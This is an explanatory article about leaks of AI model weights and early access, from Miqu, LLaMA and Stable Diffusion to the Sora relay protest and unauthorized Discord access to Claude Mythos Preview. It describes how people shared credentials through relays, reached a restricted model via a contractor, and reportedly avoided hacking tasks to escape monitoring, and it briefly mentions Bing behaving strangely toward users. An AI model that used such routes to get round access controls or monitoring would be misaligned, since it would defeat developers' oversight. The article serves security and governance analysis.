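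Miqu's advantage over official open models was brief, and none of its scores would attract attention today. Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard in mid-2024 because the leading models' scores were bunching near the top and some models had probably been trained on the test questions. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reported that Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 43.02 and Meta's Llama 3 scored 36.67 when the new leaderboard launched. Both are about Miqu's size, and anyone could download them legally. EQ-Bench has also replaced the version that made Miqu well known, and now labels it "Legacy".

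### What did "quite openly" mean?

Mensch described Miqu as a model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly", although he also said that someone leaked it. He most likely meant that Mistral had given the weights fairly freely to its early customers, since users would not have spent days guessing what the model was if Mistral had published it. He could also have meant that the employee distributed it openly, but that is a less natural reading.

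In his interview with Gil, Mensch described a similar arrangement for Mistral's commercial models. The company shipped the weights to some customers and let them modify the model as they would an open one. If the early customers had the same arrangement, Mistral could not control who copied the weights, because a customer's engineers would need read access to adapt them, and anyone with read access can normally copy a file.

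The phrase also leaves some doubt about how clear the restriction was. Mensch implied that the customer was not supposed to share the model when he called the upload a leak. But an employee who sees a supplier hand out a model casually may not think of it as secret. Mensch may also have chosen the phrase to play down the loss, since a leak sounds less serious if the company had never guarded the model closely.

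### Why did Mistral ask only for credit?

Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, proposed an edit to the model's description on Hugging Face, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The press reported this as a comment. After miqudev accepted the edit, the page opened with the words "Leaked from" above Mistral's logo, drawn in text characters, a label that Mensch had apparently written himself.

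Mistral seemed to have no plans to get the model removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. miqudev still had all three files up about a year later. If Mistral privately asked for their removal, the request failed. Mensch has not publicly explained the decision, so his reasons can only be inferred.

One likely reason is that removal would have achieved little. In a Hugging Face thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked the site to take the model down out of respect for Mistral, but others refused to go along. One promised to share the files by torrent, which needs no central website, and another promised to upload them again if they disappeared. Converted copies were already on other accounts by the time Mensch spoke.

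Mistral could accept the leak more easily because the model was old. Mensch wrote that the company had made good progress since training it and told readers to "stay tuned". Within a month, Mistral released Mistral Large, a stronger commercial model. In the meantime, the leak gave the company a lot of free publicity, because people impressed by an old model would expect more from the next one.

The Llama 2 base is a less convincing explanation. A public dispute over the files might have raised questions about how much of the model was Meta's work, and whether Mistral had followed Meta's licence when it gave the model to customers. But Mensch brought up Llama 2 himself, which he didn't need to do if it worried him. Meta's licence also let developers own the changes they made to Llama 2, so Mistral could still have objected to the release of its own work.

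Mistral's reputation probably mattered more. The company relied on the goodwill of developers who used its open models, and those same developers were enjoying Miqu. One wrote in the removal thread that they would be disappointed if Hugging Face deleted it. Mensch had also spent the previous autumn publicly defending open models against proposed restrictions. Demanding the removal of a private model would not have contradicted that position, but it would have looked bad to many of his supporters.

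He also saw little danger in releasing a language model. He told Gil that generating text "is never an enabler of very harmful behavior". Many AI safety researchers would reject that view. A developer who believed that a leaked model could help people build weapons would have had a reason to try to get it taken down, even if some copies survived.

Mistral probably held back mainly because removal was futile and the model was old, and the company's reputation explains its friendly tone. If futility was the only reason, Mistral would presumably also hold back after a leak of its newest model, but if the model's age was decisive, it would fight such a leak.

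### A file on someone else's computers

Mistral has not named the customer or the employee, or published the terms either had agreed to. Mensch did not say how he knew where the leak came from. Mistral could have used the watermark, a hidden mark in the model, to trace the leak to one customer if each had received a differently marked copy. But the employee may have confessed, or Mistral may have had so few early customers that it could find the source by asking them.

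The discussion under modster's *Add miku.mp4 to the readme* shows that miqudev approved a joke video for the model's page on 4 February, four days after Mensch's post confirming the leak. If miqudev was the employee, the post had not scared them into silence. The account may also have belonged to someone else who got the files from the employee.

Whoever the employee was, they were able to leak the model because Mistral had given the customer a file that its staff could copy. The customer chose which employees could open the file, and any one of them could leak it. Hosted access would have kept the weights out of the employee's hands, but it would also have denied customers the freedom to run and modify the model themselves, which some wanted. Mistral was still shipping weights at the time of Mensch's interview with Gil, after the leak.

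## What happens when researchers and hosting companies get the weights first?

Mistral gave its model to a few customers. Other developers have sent weights to hundreds or thousands of approved researchers, or to the hosting companies that would run the model for the public from launch day. In three research programmes, one for Meta's LLaMA and two for versions of Stable Diffusion, unapproved people obtained the weights within weeks. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with only four partners in 2019, and there was no known leak.

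### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers for non-commercial use and considered applications case by case. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, and torrents of the model spread quickly, CyberScoop reported. One user proposed on Meta's GitHub page for the model that the company add a torrent link there.

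The leaker may have been an approved researcher, a colleague with access to the researcher's files, or someone who had lied to get approval. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites hosting copies but kept the programme running. A spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process and that Meta still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Closing the programme would have stopped researchers from getting a lawful copy without removing the leaked ones.

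Hobbyists moved quickly too. A week after the link appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop. People later used it to run Miqu.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA (US Senate, 2023). They argued that the protections around the model were so thin that Meta should have known it would spread. They asked him to explain by 15 June how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them from passing the weights on. They also asked whether Meta had considered hosted access, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's computers.

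The senators had less evidence of harm. They mentioned people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. But Meta's programme was meant for people like the Stanford researchers, so Alpaca is weak evidence of harm from the leak. The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a message in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse, so the approved copies would have written it too, and the complaint applies to giving anyone the weights of such a model, whether or not they leak.

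They conceded that some research is harder to do on a closed system than with the full model, which is the main difficulty with their suggestion of hosted access.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Meta does not appear to have published answers to the senators' questions, so the number of approved researchers is still unknown. The company later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, which suggests that it approved many researchers.

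On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released the next version to the public. *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on the model, states that anyone may use it for research or business if they follow its licence and acceptable use policy. Meta argued that openness would let more people help make the models safer and would spare small companies the cost of building their own.

The leak may have made it easier for Meta to choose open release, since the company had already lost control of LLaMA and the widespread abuse people feared had not obviously occurred. But the timing alone is poor evidence that the leak caused the decision. Meta did not give the leak as a reason, and it also had commercial motives. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta continued to support open release publicly, and in 2026 it signed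 a letter in favour of open weights with Nvidia and Microsoft, The Next Web reported.

### Two early releases of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI and its partners tried a researchers-only stage six months before LLaMA, opening applications for the weights of Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022. Just over a thousand researchers received the model, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reported that the developers described the restriction as a precaution against misuse and harm. They already planned a public release.

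The weights leaked before that release, which came on 22 August. ActuIA reported that people on 4chan used them to make nude pictures of celebrities and other pornography. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, dated the leak to 12 days after the first hosted release. Twelve days after 10 August would be the day of the public launch, so she was probably counting from an earlier stage of Stability AI's test on the chat service Discord. Nobody has established who leaked the weights. The thousand researchers are the obvious suspects, but several partner organisations also had copies.

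The leak brought the model's misuse forward by less than two weeks. The researchers had checkpoint 1.3, and according to Stability AI, the public version, 1.4, had only "a few extra training steps".

Stability AI tried early access again in June 2023 with SDXL 0.9, a test version of a larger image model. Customers could use it through the company's hosted services, while researchers could apply for the weights with an academic email address. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* gave each recipient a personal licence to use the model only for non-commercial research, and barred them from publishing it, hosting it or passing it on.

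Despite these terms, the model's weights leaked to torrent sites before the general release, which was then planned for 18 July, according to Civitai, a website where hobbyists share image models. Civitai said that a number of testers and "community creators" also had early access. The leak could have come from any of them or from a researcher, and its source was never established. Civitai had uploaded a copy but said it would not let anyone download it until Stability AI gave permission. Soon afterwards, Civitai reported that Stability AI appeared to have opened the download to everyone without an announcement.

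Civitai also warned that people were circulating malicious files disguised as SDXL. Some older formats for weights can carry hidden code that runs when a user opens the file, so someone who downloads a "leaked model" from a stranger may get a virus instead. Stability AI was releasing SDXL only in a format designed to prevent this.

### Why did GPT-2 not leak?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam, so it first published a small version with 124 million weights. It published larger versions in May and August but held back the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, until November.

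In the meantime, four institutions studied the model for OpenAI: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the arrangements. Each partner received the model under a legal agreement, generated text from it through a secure interface, or did both. The standard agreement barred partners from giving the model to anyone else or using it commercially. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks, and their liability to OpenAI was unlimited.

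In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the largest size. No partner is known to have leaked the largest GPT-2 model in the following months, before OpenAI published it.

The agreement probably helped. A university that faces unlimited liability has good reason to choose carefully which staff can open the file. But there are other explanations. Some partners may have had only the interface, and so no weights to leak. Fewer people also wanted a language model in 2019, and no large community of hobbyists was waiting to run one at home.

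A determined person could also reproduce GPT-2 without a leak. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. One student, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Another group published a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. Rival developers therefore also limit how long secrecy can delay access to a model.

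### Why the number of recipients matters

Solaiman and her co-authors at OpenAI recognised that each extra partner makes an early release more likely. A simple calculation shows how fast the risk grows. Suppose a developer sends the weights to n recipients, and each has the same probability p of leaking them. One recipient keeps the weights private with probability 1 − p. If the recipients act independently, all n of them keep the weights private with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

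1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1,000 recipients each independently have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The average number of leaks is one, but that average includes cases where several recipients leak, which offset the cases where nobody does.

| Recipients | Each leaks with probability 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
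| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

To keep the total risk of a leak at 10% with 1,000 recipients, a developer would need to choose people of whom only about one in 9,500 would ever leak. A developer probably couldn't identify such people from an application form and an academic email address.

GPT-2's staged release is only weak evidence that legal agreements work. Four partners kept the weights secret for a few months, but by the same formula, even if each had a 10% chance of leaking, which would be alarmingly high, there would be a 66% chance (0.9^4) that none of them did.

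Real recipients are not independent, and they do not all carry the same risk. Suppose a model is equally likely to be so dull that nobody would leak it or so exciting that each recipient has a 0.2% chance of leaking it. The average risk per person is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 1,000 people falls from 63% to 43%, because half the time there is no risk. More generally, when the same influences act on everyone, leaks tend to cluster in some programmes, and the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak.

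Differences between recipients, by contrast, make a leak more likely than the formula suggests when it is applied to their average risk. If 999 people would never leak and one has a 50% chance of leaking, the average risk is 0.05%. With that average, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one leak, but the true chance is 50%. Vetting most applicants carefully does little good if one reckless person gets through.

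The risk per person, p, probably also rises with the number of people, n. One of a thousand strangers who know a secret has less reason to fear being caught than someone who shares it with three people, and may feel less guilty about revealing it. A developer with thousands of applications also has less time to check each one. The count n should include everyone who can copy the file, not only the approved laboratories. Nobody has measured p for any of these programmes, so the calculation can't predict a particular leak, but it does show why a developer can trust almost every recipient and still expect a leak.

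### Leaks just before launch

Hosting companies need a model before its public release so that they can test it and have it running on launch day. If one of them sets a folder's privacy incorrectly, it can accidentally make the model public early.

Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, may have leaked this way. Meta (2024) released it on 23 July 2024. The day before, it had allegedly appeared on Hugging Face, and people were offering a download on 4chan, according to the newsletter GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* put the files at about 764 GB. That is close to the 810 GB that 405 billion weights need at 16 bits each, so the files were probably the full model rather than a quantized copy. NewBeeNLP added that a Hugging Face repository had appeared and then vanished,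 apparently because its owner had failed to make it private in time.

No one ever established who owned that repository, or whether the owner was a partner or someone at Meta. Longport, a financial news service, traced "the leak" to a GitHub page of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. But its report appears to concern the model's test scores, which also came out early, so it doesn't show that Microsoft was the source of the weights.

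Around 1 August 2025, a Hacker News post by skadamat, *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, drew attention to an unannounced OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. Commenters disagreed about whether OpenAI had revealed it by accident or on purpose, or whether someone bound to secrecy had shared its address. OpenAI has not publicly said which explanation is correct. It officially launched the model, gpt-oss-120b, and a smaller version on 5 August, the date of its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

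The material that spread in those four days seems to have been mostly information about the model's design. In one of the sample questions in *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI jokingly tells the model that details about it have leaked online and asks it to work out one of them. The models were available on more than a dozen platforms on launch day, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*. Several of those platforms had presumably received the files in advance, so a mistake could have happened in many places.

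A leak a day or two before an open release mainly spoils the announcement, because the developer was about to give up control of the weights anyway. But an earlier leak takes away the developer's option of changing its mind. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss to allow more safety tests. If a hosting company had leaked the files in June, those tests would have come too late to matter. A leak can also release a model with flaws the developer is still repairing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer can't make people who already have the weights adopt a fix.

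### Is a research programme just a slow open release?

Some critics think that giving researchers the weights first can amount to an open release, and LLaMA is their best example. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines an open model as one whose weights are widely available. By that definition, LLaMA became open in March 2023, regardless of what Meta intended. Solaiman had warned the month before that approval is "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for a model people can download. Researchers share things with colleagues without the developer being able to see it.

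However, Solaiman did not conclude that approval is useless. It still puts a barrier in front of people who want the model, and part of that barrier remains after a leak. A company that built a product on a leaked copy of LLaMA would have been publicly breaking Meta's terms, and Meta could have sued it. Llama 2 gave businesses the permission they lacked with the leaked model. This legal barrier protects the developer's commercial interests much better than it protects the public, since an anonymous fraudster has no reason to care about a licence.

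Accountability is a weaker argument for these programmes than it sounds, because approving each recipient does not necessarily reveal who leaked the weights. Nobody publicly identified the leakers of LLaMA, Stable Diffusion or SDXL 0.9. A list of a thousand approved recipients is not much help unless something in the leaked file points to one of them.

The argument about time is better, but it depends on how the developer uses the time. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, OpenAI hoped that holding back GPT-2 would give it time to test for bias and give society time to prepare for misuse and get used to such models. In the nine months OpenAI got, Cornell researchers found that 72% of readers in one group judged articles written by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The Middlebury team also trained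 versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing to see whether they would produce usable propaganda. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI concluded both the gradual release and the partnerships were worth repeating.

Stability AI's partnership had less than two weeks before the public release in August 2022, which it used to finish its licence and the filter for sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that neither was a substantial barrier, since the terms were effectively unenforceable and users could trivially disable the filter. The testers reportedly never tested how easily someone could make sexual images of real people without their consent. This was the most predictable abuse, and a longer delay would not have helped much if nobody was going to look for it.

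A developer could still benefit from outside study while sharing fewer copies of the weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that researchers would not fear losing it if they published unflattering results. A board could also pick a small group with varied expertise, instead of admitting everyone whose email address qualifies. Solaiman and colleagues proposed vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms. That would save a lot of negotiation, but one mistake in the vetting would put all of those models at risk.

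Sending weights to a thousand researchers makes sense if the developer plans to publish the model soon and could tolerate an early leak. Stable Diffusion and SDXL both met that condition. If publication would be dangerous, the developer should not rely on signed promises to keep the weights private, even with only four recipients.

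## How can early access leak when the weights stay with the developer?

Someone with early access to a hosted model can let other people use it without holding the weights. The developer can stop this by cancelling the credential they share, but only once it knows. In November 2024, OpenAI shut down a public leak of access to Sora, its video generator, within hours. In April 2026, a private online group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for two weeks, and Anthropic seems to have learned of it from a journalist.

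### How people share access

The simplest way to share access is to give someone a key or password. A server often checks only whether the key or password is valid, so it works for anyone who has it.

A person can also share access without revealing the key by building a web page that acts as a relay. A program behind the page adds the owner's key to each visitor's request, sends the request to the developer's server, and returns the answer to the visitor. Many ordinary apps work this way with the developer's permission. To the developer, all the visitors can look like one approved user.

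The model stays on the developer's servers, so when the developer cancels an access key, everyone using it loses access at once. For this reason, Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, considered the exposure of Sora much less damaging than a leak of its code and weights would have been.

### The Sora protest

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. Nine months later, it was still available only to invited testers, including several hundred artists. On 26 November, some of them put up a relay on Hugging Face under the name PR-Puppets. Anyone could use it to make high-definition clips with Sora, up to 10 seconds long.

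No weights got out, although many headlines said that Sora itself had leaked. Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the page's code, found that it sent requests straight to OpenAI using a fixed set of credentials, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The code also revealed unannounced features, such as preset visual styles and what was probably a faster "turbo" version of the model.

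More people tried the page than it could handle. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users* (2024), the page worked for a few hours before OpenAI cut it off. OpenAI said it had "temporarily paused user access" while it investigated. The pause apparently applied to every early tester, including those who had no part in the protest.

The artists published an open letter with the page. They wrote that OpenAI, a company worth about $150 billion, was relying on hundreds of artists to find bugs, give feedback and experiment with Sora without pay. A few would win a competition to have their Sora films screened, which the group thought was worth far less than the publicity OpenAI would get. OpenAI also insisted on approving every video before a tester could share it. The artists had joined as creative partners and "red teamers", people who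 look for ways to make a system fail or misbehave, but had come to believe that OpenAI mainly wanted them as advertising, which they called "art washing".

The group did not object to AI art. In the letter, they recommended several open video models that artists could use instead. They acknowledged that many artists lack the technical skill to run these models, and asked companies to make such tools easier to use and to pay artists fairly.

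OpenAI rejected the accusations. A spokesperson said that taking part was voluntary and that testers didn't have to give feedback or even use Sora. The company had given them free access and promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events. It required testers only to use Sora responsibly and to keep confidential details private during development. It also said the artists had helped it prioritize features and safeguards.

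The two accounts are mostly compatible. Nobody forced the artists to work, and plenty of people would happily test an unreleased tool for free in exchange for access. But if the testers shaped Sora as much as OpenAI said, they did valuable work without pay. The confidentiality rule may explain why OpenAI wanted to see videos before testers posted them, but it is still awkward for a red teamer to need the company's approval before showing the public what a product does badly.

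OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December, so the protest let the public try it only 13 days early.

### The report about Mythos Preview

Losing control of Claude Mythos Preview was more serious. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working exploits for them. Anthropic announced the model's restricted launch, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026.

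Press accounts differ on how many organisations were in the project. Many give a total of 40, but The Next Web counted 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations. The larger total is probably right. Anthropic added 150 organisations in June, bringing the number to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so there must have been about 50 before.

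On 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of other people apparently had access to the model too. They belonged to a private Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased AI models. The group reportedly used the access of a member who worked for a contractor, and guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named its other models. It had been using Mythos regularly since the day of the announcement.

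Project Glasswing's restrictions mainly limited which customers could use the model, but the group got access through a company that worked for Anthropic. None of the organisations in the project seems to have been involved.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed much less than the headlines suggested. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor environment, a computer system it reserves for outside contractors, and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. It repeated this to CBS News the next day (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). Neither statement confirmed that the group had used Mythos, when it had started, or how it had got in. The company had only just begun to investigate, so the lack of evidence of wider damage was not yet very reassuring.

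Almost everything else came from one unnamed person, who gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos that day, but it can't establish that the group had been using it since 7 April or what it had done with the model.

The person also had reason to make the group seem harmless. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* quotes the source as saying that the members were interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them". They had been building simple websites, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. If fear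 of getting caught was the members' only reason, they might behave differently if they found a safer way in.

The source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement, because a contractor that evaluates models might have several in the same environment.

In late April, the scope of the access was still unclear and nobody had publicly identified the contractor, as Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation since. The company presumably closed the route after learning of it, but there is no public account of when, or of how many people had used the model by then.

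### Why one leak lasted hours and the other weeks

| | Sora, November 2024 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Protest against unpaid work and OpenAI's control over what testers shared | Curiosity about new models, according to the source |
| Duration | A few hours | About two weeks when Bloomberg reported it, according to the source |
| How it came to light | The artists announced it | A source told Bloomberg |
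| Unauthorized users | Unknown, but open to anyone | A handful, according to the source |
| Reversibility | OpenAI ended the access, but people kept their videos | Anthropic could end the access, but not erase what the group had learned |

The two leaks lasted for different lengths of time mostly because the people behind them had different motives. The artists were protesting and needed an audience, so they made sure that OpenAI would find out immediately. The Discord group wanted to keep using the model, and every extra user would have made discovery more likely. Access leaks that reach the most people may therefore be the easiest to stop, and a developer may never hear about the small ones.

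As far as is publicly known, neither developer discovered the leak through its own monitoring. The same was true of the xAI key that Marko Elez published, which an outsider pointed out. These cases can't show how often monitoring works, because a developer that catches a shared credential has no reason to announce it.

Still, the reported behaviour of the Mythos group suggests a weakness in monitoring. A system that looks for dangerous requests would not flag someone building a simple website. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to notice that unauthorized people were using the model. That is harder when the requests come through a contractor whose job is to try all sorts of things with a model. Monitoring may have helped anyway, if fear of it kept the group from hacking.

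### What cancelling access leaves behind

How much it helps to cancel a credential, or revoke it, depends on what people have already got from the model.

After the Sora leak, people who had used the relay had some short videos. The videos could be harmful if they showed real people in invented scenes, but OpenAI's filters would still have applied to requests from the relay. Blaho's findings about the unannounced features were also public by then, though they mainly interested competitors and fans.

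With Mythos, a single answer could be worth more to an attacker than weeks of further access. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Someone who learned of a flaw like that from the model could use it long after Anthropic had revoked their access. If Anthropic had records of the group's requests, it could still repair some of the damage by warning the makers of any software the group had examined. It would have no records of requests made to leaked weights.

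### Who else loses access

OpenAI's suspension of all early testers prevented the group of testers who had organised the protest from setting up another relay while the company worked out who was involved. The relay used a fixed set of credentials, and OpenAI could probably have identified and cancelled only those. But another member of the group might then have put up a new page with their own credentials.

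Because of the protest, hundreds of artists lost access to the tool for a time, though most had presumably done nothing wrong. Some may have been halfway through a film or preparing an entry for the competition. The protesters were complaining about these artists' unpaid work, but the protest did not get them paid.

Even so, the artists were volunteers using an experimental product that OpenAI had never promised to keep running. A general suspension would have done much more harm in the case of Mythos. On the day Bloomberg published its report, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Suspending every organisation in Project Glasswing would have interrupted work like this and left other flaws open for longer, which could have helped attackers.

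Anthropic did not announce a general suspension. It needed one less than OpenAI did, because the reported route ran through a single vendor's environment, which Anthropic could close without affecting Mozilla or anyone else.

If a developer doesn't know whose access has leaked, it must either cut off innocent users or let the leak continue while it investigates. Cutting everyone off makes sense when the model is dangerous and strangers are actively using it, provided the approved users can wait. OpenAI's testers could wait, but the risk from a few more hours of video clips was fairly small. Its decision to cut off all of them is therefore easier to justify as a way to keep control of an unreleased product than as a safety measure. Developers can make this choice easier by giving each user a separate credential and by telling testers in advance that they may be suspended for somebody else's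 breach.

### Does a limited launch mean thousands of users?

David Lindner, the security officer who estimated that thousands of people had access to Mythos, thought a leak was nearly inevitable. The formula for leaks among researchers supports his view. If 5,000 people each independently had a 0.1% chance of sharing their access with an outsider, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99%.

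The publicity may have raised the risk for each person. Tim Mackey, who works on software supply chains at the security firm Black Duck, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was in effect a challenge to get hold of the model. That is plausible, but this group already collected information about unreleased models and would probably have tried anyway.

But a leak of access does much less harm than a leak of weights, so a developer can accept a higher chance of one. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and it could do that even if some outsiders used the model. If Anthropic had released Mythos to the public on 7 April, any criminal could have tried it that day. Limiting it to a few thousand approved people and a handful of hobbyists would still have been a large improvement.

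This defence fails if more dangerous people also got in. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could reach the model, China already had. John Gruber made a similar argument in *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (Daring Fireball, 2026). He argued that if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says, the company made a colossal mistake, and if the leak doesn't matter, the company exaggerated the danger.

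Lindner's conclusion goes beyond what is known, because there is no public evidence that a foreign government used Mythos, and the Discord group had a member inside a contractor, which most outsiders lack. His worry is still reasonable, because an intelligence service could recruit such a person and, unlike the group, would not show a journalist its access. Gruber's dilemma leaves out the possibility that the model was dangerous but the group happened not to use it dangerously. In that case Anthropic was lucky, and the lack of harm does not show that its security was good.

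Restricting access also has a drawback even when it works, because the developer may leave out people who need the model. The hobbyists had Mythos before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure and, as Tech Brew pointed out, was reportedly not in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic evidently decided that the benefits of wider access outweighed the risk. On 2 June it added 150 organisations from 15 countries, including companies in power, healthcare and communications. Lindner had warned in April that each addition would make a leak more likely, and he was probably right. But the reported leak came through a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and that contractor might have had the same access even if Anthropic had launched Mythos with only five customers.

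## What should an agreement with a partner or customer say?

Partners who build a model together need to agree on who can approve its release. Customers and testers need to know who may use the model, what they may copy, and what they will owe if it leaks. Written terms can't stop a person from uploading a file, but they can strengthen a complaint afterward. Stability AI's complaint about Stable Diffusion 1.5 was weak largely because the company never produced a written promise from Runway.

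### Building a model together

A joint-development agreement should state who owns each checkpoint and anything made from it, whether by further training, quantization or merging. A clause that refers only to "the model" is not enough, because the partners keep training it and people change employers. Robin Rombach, for example, joined Stability AI in the same autumn that Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5.

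An ownership clause may protect less than it appears to, since it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. The partners should therefore also promise not to publish any checkpoint without written consent. That promise holds whoever owns the weights, but binds only the people and organisations that sign it. For Stable Diffusion, the signatories would have needed to include Stability AI, Runway and the Munich university, and perhaps Rombach and Patrick Esser personally, since they were named as copyright owners.

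The agreement should also reserve the model's name for the developer. Such a clause could have forced Runway to call its upload something else, which would have spared users some confusion, but the weights would still have been public.

A veto over publication needs a deadline, or a partner can block a release forever by not answering. The agreement also has to say whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If silence counts as consent after, say, 30 days, a worried partner has to object by then, but a serious safety test may take longer. If it counts as refusal, a partner can still block the release by not answering. Consent by silence would have suited Stable Diffusion, which everyone planned to publish anyway. For a model that could help people attack computer systems, refusal is the safer default, and someone outside the partnership should be able to break a deadlock.

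OpenAI's October 2025 deal with Microsoft, its largest investor, lets OpenAI release open-weight models that meet agreed capability thresholds, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*. Because the thresholds are set in advance, the companies don't have to negotiate each release, though they could still disagree about whether a particular model meets them.

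The same deal also requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has built artificial general intelligence, or AI that rivals humans, TechRadar reported. Under the original contract, OpenAI alone could make that declaration, and Microsoft could then lose access to future models. Partners could use a similar panel for a disputed release. The panel would need its own deadline, and the partners should choose its members before a dispute arises.

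A veto over publication also does little if the partner is entitled to receive every new model and put it into products. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on an AI safety forum, raised this worry about the original deal, under which OpenAI seemed to owe Microsoft every model below a very high level of capability. It argued that a model could be dangerous well below that level, and that OpenAI's caution would then matter less than Microsoft's. The post was tentative because the contract was not public. Still, a developer should keep the right to withhold a model that fails its safety tests, even from a partner that paid for it.

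### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft also had a procedure for approving releases, but Microsoft bypassed it in 2022. Their joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models for serious risks. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. They had also agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", which seems to cover a partner building the model into its own product.

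In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described the episode to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* and said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test. When the board found out, through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the system out more widely.

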